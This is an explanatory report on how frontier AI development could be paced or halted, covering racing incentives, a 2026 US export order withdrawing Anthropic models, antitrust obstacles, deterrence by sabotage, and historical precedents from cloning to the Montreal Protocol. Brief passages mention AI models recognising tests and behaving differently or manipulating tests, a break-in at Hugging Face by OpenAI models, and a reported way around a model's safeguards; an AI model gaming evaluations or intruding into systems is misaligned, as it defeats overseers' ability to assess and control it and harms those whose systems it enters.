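Secrecy makes pacing harder. If safety advances at half of full speed and a company can hide its best model for six months, the company can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the risk is between the two limits, pacing can last only if rivals notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which supports the first of Amodei's three steps. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the delays could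 be longer and the secrets better guarded.

The companies in the model count a disaster only as lost profit, so companies that also cared about other people's lives would find it easier to slow down. But even under the pacing pattern, a company that is already far beyond what anyone knows how to make safe keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it more than the risk of a disaster does. If today's leading companies are in that position, trusting one another would not be enough to slow them down, and somebody else would have to make racing less profitable.

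## How companies and states could be made to comply

Detecting cheating does little good unless someone can stop it before the cheater benefits. Governments can do this most easily to companies on their own territory, as the American government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The order to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and its sister model, Mythos 5, mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it would disable both models for everyone, because it had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from Americans.

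The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement that MLex (2026) published. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one exporter that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials often use these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Officials can issue the letters quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that this one had not been reviewed by other departments and did not need to be.

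Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not one. And it applied a rule about a few countries to all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its powers.

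On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Other companies had noticed the controls. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners and waited for approval to expand access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

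So the American government can stop a release within hours, at least when the company cooperates. Stopping training would be harder. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available, but nobody outside Anthropic could have seen whether the company was training a successor. The order did not forbid training a successor, and it allowed Anthropic's American employees to use the withdrawn models to do so.

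Export law is a poor tool for stopping training because it applies to things that leave the country or reach foreigners. Mayer Brown thinks that, on a broad reading, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop AI systems. This requirement would slow laboratories that depend on foreign researchers, but an all-American team could carry on. Just Security argued in June that a general permit system would need authority from an existing law or a new one. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review. A similar law covering training would be fairly easy to enforce against known companies, since a large data centre has an address and an electricity supplier.

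### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to offer customers less. This creates a problem for companies that will slow down only if their rivals do.

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for pacing, Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They also cite the statement on pacing that senior employees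 signed in July.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to a private agreement. It is doubtful that there was one, because American courts usually want more evidence than competitors making similar statements or behaving alike. But a real pacing agreement, with limits and inspectors, would provide that evidence.

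Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Uren describes two ways to protect cooperation on safety. Officials could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, or Congress could create an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for similar protection when the government invited comments on its guidance for business collaborations.

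These ideas would do more to help companies share research than to help them agree to slow down. Two companies can share a test for deceptive models and still sell the same products. If they agree to postpone a training run, their customers wait longer for a better model, which is the harm the plaintiffs complain about.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation, but the companies made voluntary commitments to the White House later that month.

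A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem. Courts could also enforce it, whereas they would not punish a company for breaking an illegal agreement. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) write that pacing requires, among other things, a government that turns the industry's consensus into binding rules. They doubt that Congress will act in time. Until it does, companies can take Amodei's first step, since each can invite in outside evaluators without any agreement with its rivals.

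### From restarting to military force

The American and Chinese governments have no such authority over each other. Each can only threaten to respond, and the threat deters cheating only if the other side believes it and the response would work in time. In Gan's main example, the response window is 12 months when a joint pause begins and shrinks to less than six months after two years.

| Response | Would a rival believe the threat? | Would it work within 6 to 12 months? |
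|---|---|---|
| Restart one's own development | Usually, but less so if both sides think a race would be catastrophic | Yes, if the chips and staff are ready |
| Stop selling chips | Only partly, after years of concessions | Mostly too slow, because chips already delivered keep working |
| Impose wider trade sanctions | Depends on how much the sender would lose | Rarely |
| Sabotage data centres | Yes, if the attacker can deny it | Perhaps, but the delay is hard to predict |
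| Bomb data centres | Hardly, against a nuclear power, unless it seems close to dominating everyone | Yes, if the attacker knows where they are |

If a rival breaks the agreement, a government's simplest response is to restart its own AI development, which needs nobody's permission. But this punishes the rival for endangering the world by making the danger worse. A government is more likely to restart in time if it keeps a research team and a large computing cluster ready, but its rival might take those preparations as a sign that it is about to cheat.

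Cutting off a country's chip supply would work more slowly than its prominence in these debates suggests. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year and imports account for half of the growth. Six months after imports stopped completely, the country would still have about 85% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The cut-off would not stop a project that was six months from success. Remote switches built into the chips could work at once, but only if both countries had agreed to install them.

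### Throttling as a bargaining tool

A measure that takes effect slowly can still help persuade a rival to sign an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI progress, to encourage a mutual deal.

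If both countries slow down equally, the one in front keeps its lead, as Amodei hopes the United States will. China could reasonably prefer a race it has some chance of winning. Suppose its leaders put that chance at 40% and value a safe but permanent second place as much as a 25% chance of winning. Then they will refuse the deal. If throttling would cut their chance of winning to 15%, they should accept it.

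The threat would pressure China to agree by making refusal worse. It would work only if the United States lifted its restrictions once China signed, because otherwise China would have no reason to make concessions. Plan A instead seeks China's agreement by offering to let it catch up.

China has recent reasons to doubt the threat. In 2025 it linked its export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, to American chip restrictions, according to RANE (2025). RANE expected Trump's willingness to ease controls to encourage further demands. In December the administration agreed to let China buy more advanced chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributed this to fear of disrupting trade and said the United States had got little in return. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had gone nine months without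 adding anyone to its export blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, though it was also asking Congress to more than double its enforcement budget.

A cut-off would hurt American companies too. Lawfare reports that Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. China has also been preparing for a cut-off. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in the autumn of 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Smuggling suggests that many Chinese companies still want them, but the threat of a cut-off will lose force as China makes more of its own chips.

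American policy could still harden. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group considers both a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing, and expects a policy between the two. That would be a problem for Salib's proposal, which needs controls strict enough to frighten China and a president willing to trade them away, but only for a slowdown.

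Threats might also convince China that safety is an excuse to contain it. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. Thorbecke, writing a month before Salib's article, wanted the talks kept apart from the trade dispute. That would make a first conversation easier, but the United States would be giving up one of its strongest peaceful means of pressure, controls on chips, when the two sides began to discuss real limits.

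### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival that tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate them. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally bomb the data centres. Expecting this should deter every country from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments build large data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

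MAIM's big advantage over a treaty is that nobody has to sign it. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A missile launch is easy to see, and both sides know what retaliation would do. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubts that governments could see a rival's progress well enough or be confident that sabotage would stop it. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that waiting until AI has begun to improve itself would leave too little time to respond, and he wants earlier and clearer red lines.

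Even successful sabotage may cause only a short delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. An AI project may recover just as fast, because its developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and might build a new data centre in about four months. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, especially if nobody would sell the country new ones.

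Sabotage would work best against a country that openly seized its own declared data centres, since other governments would know where to strike. It can't stop a project that nobody has found. Fear of sabotage could also lead governments to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make inspections harder.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of countries that could start without the superpowers, use trade restrictions to persuade others to join, and eventually grow strong enough to deter the United States or China from trying to build superintelligence. A larger coalition would also be more likely to notice a breach. If each of ten countries had an independent 20% chance of detecting one, the chance that at least one country would do so is about 89%. In reality, they would often rely on the same satellites and informants,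 so the gain would be smaller.

If more countries could decide for themselves when to attack, a mistaken attack would also become more likely. If each had a 2% chance per year of mistaking a legal project for an illegal one, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 4% a year with two countries and 18% with ten. A coalition should therefore let any member raise an alarm but require several to agree before anyone attacks, even though reaching agreement would use up part of the response window.

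### Brakes agreed in advance

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the United States and China to agree in advance on when they would slow down. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from the premise that neither government gains from losing control of AI, even though they disagree about surveillance, censorship and military use. They could therefore set those disputes aside and negotiate only about catastrophic risks.

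Under this pact, the two countries would agree on warning signs that a dangerous capability was approaching. Wagman suggests watching for AI doing much more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual increases in computing power, and development methods that make it harder to see what AI systems are doing. If the signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached that capability.

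Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly. The countries would only need to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement was the better choice. The pact therefore doesn't require them to trust each other's intentions, but it still requires inspections and consequences for cheating.

Agreeing in advance on when and how to slow development would help with two problems that other responses struggle to solve. A government would not have to decide during a crisis whether to give up a lead, and a country that failed to slow down would show that it was violating the agreement. Acting on an early warning sign would also leave more time to respond than waiting for the dangerous capability itself.

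Enforcement would depend heavily on who judged the warning signs. Computing power is easy to measure, but two governments could argue for months about whether a model had tried to manipulate a test. If both had to agree before slowing or halting development, either could refuse and keep going, but a government able to act alone could halt its rival's industry on a pretext. Letting either country trigger a short pause, but requiring both to agree to extend it, would limit the damage from either kind of abuse. The thresholds for action would also be hard to choose, because AI already does so much of the work of building AI that a pact might have to start slowing development on the day it began.

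Efforts against money laundering offer one way to penalize cheating without force. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman chaired, has no army or court. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat business with those countries as riskier. A similar list for AI could lead chipmakers and cloud companies to cut off countries that refused inspections. This would put strong pressure on a country that imports all its chips, but little on the United States or China.

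### Non-members and small states

A country outside the agreement could attract companies that wanted to escape the rules. Most such countries are easier to restrain than China because they have few advanced chips and can't make more. Members could stop a project there by refusing to supply chips, years before it became dangerous. A chip embargo works slowly, but that matters much less against a country that starts far behind.

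The American government also showed in June 2026 that it could cut off every foreign user of a leading model in a day. The threat of a cutoff is powerful against a country whose businesses run on American AI, and a cutoff works far faster than an embargo. But it gives other countries, including allies that had done nothing wrong, a strong reason to build their own models. An agreement that guaranteed its members access would weaken their reason to do so.

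Force is more credible against a small state than against a nuclear power, but it is hard to justify legally. A treaty does not bind countries that haven't joined it, and it can't give its members a right to bomb them. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Attacking a data centre because it might produce superintelligence in two years would be doubtful as self-defence. The Council could approve sanctions or an attack against a small country's project, but the United States and China can each veto any action against their own.

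Small states would notice that they were accepting limits written by the two biggest developers, who could break them more safely than anyone else. Benefits like those in Plan A would give small states reasons to join that don't depend on threats. Members would still need to watch a few countries closely, especially those with nuclear weapons. Attacking those countries' data centres could start a nuclear war, so members would have to rely on stopping the chips before they arrived.

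## What human cloning and other restrained technologies show

No international agreement has limited how capable AI may become, so people debating whether one could work often look to the history of other technologies. Human cloning is a favourite example among campaigners for a halt. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many people expected a cloned baby to follow. Almost 30 years later, nobody has credibly reported producing one.

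### Cloning after Dolly

To make Dolly, scientists replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep. The egg grew into an embryo, which they implanted in a third sheep. In people, the same method could serve two purposes. In reproductive cloning, doctors would implant the embryo to produce a baby. In research cloning, scientists destroy the embryo by taking its stem cells, which they hope to use to grow tissue for patients.

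Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, but disagreement about research cloning blocked most attempts at a shared law. An exception in January 1998 was the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), a binding treaty that prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another. It has eight short articles, sets up no inspections, and allows a country to leave with a few months' notice. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that have ratified it. Nine more, including France and Italy, have signed without ratifying, and Germany, Britain and Russia have never signed. The Netherlands signed but declared that "human being" meant only someone who has been born, which left room for research on embryos.

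France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but governments could not agree on one. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the four years of dispute that followed. Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning, while others wanted to pursue research cloning and rejected a ban on both. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", whose wording each government could interpret as it liked.

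The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The speeches summarised by the United Nations (2005) show that the countries that voted against it did not support reproductive cloning. China voted against the declaration but promised to keep opposing reproductive cloning. Britain's representative complained that the Assembly had missed a chance to ban it, and Singapore's said that everyone still agreed it should be banned.

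UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, tried again in 2008. Its working group recommended a treaty that year, more discussion in 2009, and a treaty again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the question in 2011. By then Germany, which had helped start the effort, preferred to leave things as they were.

The American Congress split in the same way. According to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, the House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A 2007 bill to ban only reproductive cloning failed in the House, 204 to 213. By 2015 there was still no federal ban, and more than half the states had no law on cloning. The Food and Drug Administration claimed in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. But it made this claim in a letter sent only to research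 review boards, and it took no further action.

So a treaty can fail even when almost everyone wants its central ban, if governments also try to settle a related question. An AI treaty could easily fail the same way. Many governments might agree never to build superintelligence but disagree about large training runs or research into better methods. The cloning negotiators could have made a simple compromise and banned only the implanting of cloned embryos, which is a separate step. Building superintelligence has no such separate last step, so a treaty against it would have to cover some of the disputed work.

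Lawmakers also had trouble defining what they were banning. Langlois notes that most national laws mention only the technique that produced Dolly, so they don't cover newer ones. Canada avoided this in 2004 by banning the creation of a human clone "by using any technique". Limits on training compute have the same weakness as the narrower cloning laws, since developers can improve a model in ways that don't count toward the limit.

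### Why nobody has cloned a person

Laws probably explain little of the restraint on human cloning. Seven years after Dolly, fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Special report* (2004). The countries without a ban included the United States and others with the scientists and equipment to attempt it. By 2007 more than 50 countries had bans, but the United Nations University's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* still predicted that a clone would arrive soon. Brendan Tobin, who co-wrote the report, told IPS, a news agency, that human clones were "absolutely inevitable".

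A few people claimed to be trying to clone a human. *Cloning*, a summary of bills before Congress, records that Clonaid, a company connected with the Raelian religious movement, announced the first cloned baby in December 2002. The company never produced any evidence for its claim.

Cloning is also inefficient and dangerous. Scientists had cloned 25 species of mammal by the end of 2024, but only 0.1% to 5% of the eggs they prepared became living animals (Samiec, 2024, *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*). Monkeys were especially difficult. A Chinese team finally succeeded by implanting 79 embryos, which resulted in two healthy babies (VOA, 2018, *Move Over, Dolly*). At that rate, a clinic that implanted one embryo in each woman would need about 40 women for every cloned child.

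Even those monkeys were clones of a fetus. The team also tried to clone adult monkeys, which is closer to what most people imagine human cloning to be, but those babies lived for only a few hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *The First Monkey Clones Produced by Method that Made Dolly* (2018). Rhesus monkeys were harder still to clone. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues put 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogate mothers and got one live birth, and the baby died within a day. They then replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with that of a normally fertilised one. With this method, 113 embryos yielded one healthy male, which was still alive after two years.

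There is also little to gain from cloning a person. Dieter Egli, a researcher at Columbia University, told VOA that he couldn't think of "a strong benefit". The best reason the law professor Henry Greely could think of was that grieving parents might want a copy of a dead child. Armies have no use for clones either, since a clone takes about 20 years to grow up and is then an ordinary person.

It is harder to tell how much disgust contributed. People have cloned dogs, cats and polo ponies despite the poor success rate, so inefficiency alone does not stop cloning when somebody will pay for it. The same failures would be unacceptable in humans, and Jose Cibelli, a cloning scientist, called an attempt "criminal" because of the lost pregnancies. But this is partly an objection to the danger, and he expected "a big ethical dilemma" if cloning ever became efficient in monkeys.

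Meanwhile, research cloning continued. *Advance in the Role of Epigenetic Reprogramming*, a scientific review, dates the first stem cells from cloned human embryos to 2013. The work took place in Oregon, which had no law on cloning. Scientists have therefore improved most of the steps needed to clone a person and have mainly refrained from the last one. An AI agreement that prohibited only the release of powerful models would similarly allow the work leading up to release to continue.

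Low demand and medical danger were probably the main restraints on human cloning. Disgust and the law helped by keeping respectable scientists and investors away, but they have never had to hold back a technology that was safe, useful and profitable.

### The edited babies

Human embryo editing gives some idea of what happens when a similar taboo covers a more useful technology. CRISPR, a DNA-editing tool developed in 2012, made editing far easier than cloning. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited baby was born later.

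China's health ministry had prohibited this since 2003, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that he received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) adds that the trial was secret and that he is banned for life from working in reproductive medicine.

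Supporters of restraint can fairly point out that China punished one of its own scientists, although no treaty required it to, and that other scientists did not rush to copy him. But the authorities had not stopped his small team from breaking the rules, and the punishment came only after the births, once the work had become public. With AI, discovering a breach only after the project had succeeded could be far too late.

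Investors have since become interested. 凤凰网科技's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes several American companies that hope to edit embryos. Two of them closed within the past year, one because it ran out of money and the other because its founders fell out. A third, Preventive, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman. A co-founder of one of the failed companies started a new one, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. According to Stein's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), it is trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. In June, scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) describes the alarm among other researchers.

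Parents might pay a lot to spare a child an inherited disease, and some supporters also hope to influence traits such as intelligence. This may be why the taboo on editing looks weaker than the one on cloning. The money involved is still tiny by AI standards, as Preventive's $30 million would buy about 750 H100 chips.

### Asilomar and graded rules

The best precedent for a phased entry is probably the pause in recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some of these experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus, for example, might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

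In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that depended on the risk. Low-risk experiments could be done in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

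Plan A has a similar structure, with a short stop followed by permission to do more as the evidence improves. But restraint was easier for the biologists because there were few laboratories, most depended on public grants that the government could withdraw, and almost no companies were involved yet. A scientist who waited six months risked a rival publishing first, whereas waiting in AI could mean losing a war or a trillion-dollar market.

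The safety evidence was also easier to interpret than it would be for AI. If researchers handle a microbe for years and nobody falls ill, that is a good sign. Several years of AI development without an accident would be weaker evidence that the next step was safe, because some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently, which a microbe can't do.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether rivals can give up something of great military value. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing them, without a treaty or inspections. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed, and within two months it had exploded the most powerful bomb in history. It must have prepared during the pause. The United States began underground tests within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

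This is the danger in Gan's model, where one side prepares a restart and the other needs time to respond. But the example is not a simple case of cheating, because the United States had declared at the end of 1959 that it was free to resume, and France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960. The pause was fragile partly because nobody had agreed how it should end.

The 1963 treaty that followed lasted much longer. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. Underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, remained legal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers went on to build tens of thousands more warheads.

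The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five countries that already had them. Those five could keep their weapons for the time being but promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the option of building them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine.

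The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of nuclear weapons impressively well, given how valuable they are. Its inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because these are hard to make, and under the plans for AI, inspectors would concentrate on chips for the same reason. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited, and the inspectors discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

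The treaty also required least of the countries furthest ahead. An AI halt would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to lose from it. A closer parallel would have been a 1950 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to build the hydrogen bomb. Some American scientists had wanted such an agreement, but both countries built the bomb within a few years.

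### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

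This is a problem for any plan that relies on whistleblowers to reveal a covert AI project. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions about the Soviet program, but well over a decade passed before an insider gave them a detailed account. A 12-month response window would have closed long before then. AI inspectors would have some advantages, such as chip records and the right to visit sites, and people in most countries can talk more freely than Soviet scientists could. But China would be one of the hardest places for a whistleblower to speak out.

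The Soviet Union went to this trouble for weapons of doubtful military use. In *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests treating forbidden AI work like an illegal bioweapons programme, but then says the comparison is poor because biological weapons have never been crucial to any country's arsenal, they have no positive use, and people who want to study microbes have plenty of other work to do. The participant thinks none of this is true of AI, and that the policing needed could be repressive and ineffective.

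### The ozone timetable

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can follow a schedule for many years and change it as they learn more. In 1987 they agreed to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These chemicals, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Expert panels regularly reviewed the evidence, and governments twice brought the deadline forward, so that rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

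Several parts of the Montreal Protocol would suit a phased entry to AGI, especially the regular reviews, the later deadlines for poorer countries and the trade rules that made it costly to stay out. Cheating was also easy to notice. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. The scientists needed only air samples, which they could take without entering a factory or asking permission, but nothing comparable would reveal a secret training run.

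The companies that made CFCs could also sell substitutes for them. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support a phase-out once it expected to profit from the replacements. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to be a similar substitute for AGI, but a company that believes AGI could do most of the world's work will not consider a narrower tool an equally good product.

### A three-month pause that never ended

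After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors shut down for three months, and they never restarted. That summer parliament voted to close all the others by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

Opponents of an AI pause similarly fear that it could become permanent. No one can strictly prove that a model is safe, so a government that demanded proof might never allow development to resume. People who wanted to protect their jobs could also campaign to extend the pause, whatever safety researchers had learned.

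Germany is a weaker example than it seems, because the government had decided to give up nuclear power about ten years before Fukushima. It extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, and after the accident it returned to the original policy, which was popular. Germany could also close its reactors without worrying that France would gain a decisive advantage by keeping its own. Rivals that paused AI development would face much more pressure to resume.

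Who runs a pause may matter more than how long it is supposed to last. Scientists who wanted to get back to work ran the Asilomar pause, and they did so within months. Politicians facing frightened voters controlled Germany's pause. A pause organised by AI companies would therefore probably end too early, while one imposed by governments after a disaster might outlast the reason for it.

### Comparing AI with the other cases

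The table gives rough judgements of each technology as it stood when its main limits began. "Visible harm" means harm the public could already see, including harm to animals.

| Technology | Profit | Military value | Ease of detecting a breach | Capable actors | Visible harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low | None | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | High in animals | No confirmed births |
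| Embryo editing | Low, now rising | None | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | Low | Three known births, then prison |
| Recombinant DNA | Low at first | Low at first | Low | Dozens of laboratories | None | Short pause, then graded rules |
| Nuclear weapons | High for civilian power | Very high | High for tests, medium for secret plants | A few states, then dozens | Very high | Slower spread; large arsenals remain |
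| Biological weapons | None | Medium | Low | Many states | Medium | Wide ban, huge Soviet breach |
| CFCs | High, with substitutes | Low | High | A few large producers | High | Nearly complete phase-out |
| German nuclear power | High | None | Very high | One government | High, in Japan | Permanent closure |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for large data centres, low for research | A few companies, more each year | Low so far | Undecided |

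AI is easier to restrain in some ways, because only a few companies can build frontier models and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But no other technology in the table combines such large profits with such high military value. Nuclear technology comes closest, and the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not get the leading countries to give them up.

The agreements that required the largest sacrifices from governments or companies also followed visible harm: Hiroshima, the fallout from nuclear tests, the hole in the ozone layer and Fukushima. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models worried many people in the industry but killed nobody. If AI follows the same pattern, governments may not accept strict limits until after a serious accident, and people who want a halt fear that the first one could be too severe to recover from.

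### How much the comparison can prove

Aguirre argues from history that AGI is not inevitable. He lists nuclear technologies, space weapons, environmentally destructive processes, eugenics and human bioengineering as areas where people have set limits. This is a good argument against the claim that humanity always builds whatever it can, since one real exception is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show that AI is likely to be another exception.

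Opponents of a long pause reply that cloning never attracted several rich companies determined to achieve it. The rewards of AI are larger and arrive sooner, and the chips it needs have many other uses that nobody wants to ban. One opponent guesses that cloning a single person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training an AGI could eventually cost only about $1 million. A trained model can also be copied as often as its owner likes, whereas cloning a baby produces only one baby. People also don't feel the disgust towards a chatbot that they feel towards a cloned child.

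Defenders of the comparison answer that the world has prevented human clones without becoming a police state, and that a taboo on AGI could grow as people come to believe it might kill them. They also note that attitudes can change quickly, as they did when the Nazis made eugenics repellent in many countries where it had been respectable. Disgust at AGI might come once robots start taking people's jobs. For many years, they argue, governments would need to restrict only large collections of chips, not ordinary computers.

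The opponents are right about the incentives. The taboo against embryo editing, for example, began to weaken when companies saw a use for the technology. Attitudes toward AI could change, as the defenders say, but a taboo usually takes a long time to form, and this one would have to form while more than a billion people were using AI and mostly finding it helpful.

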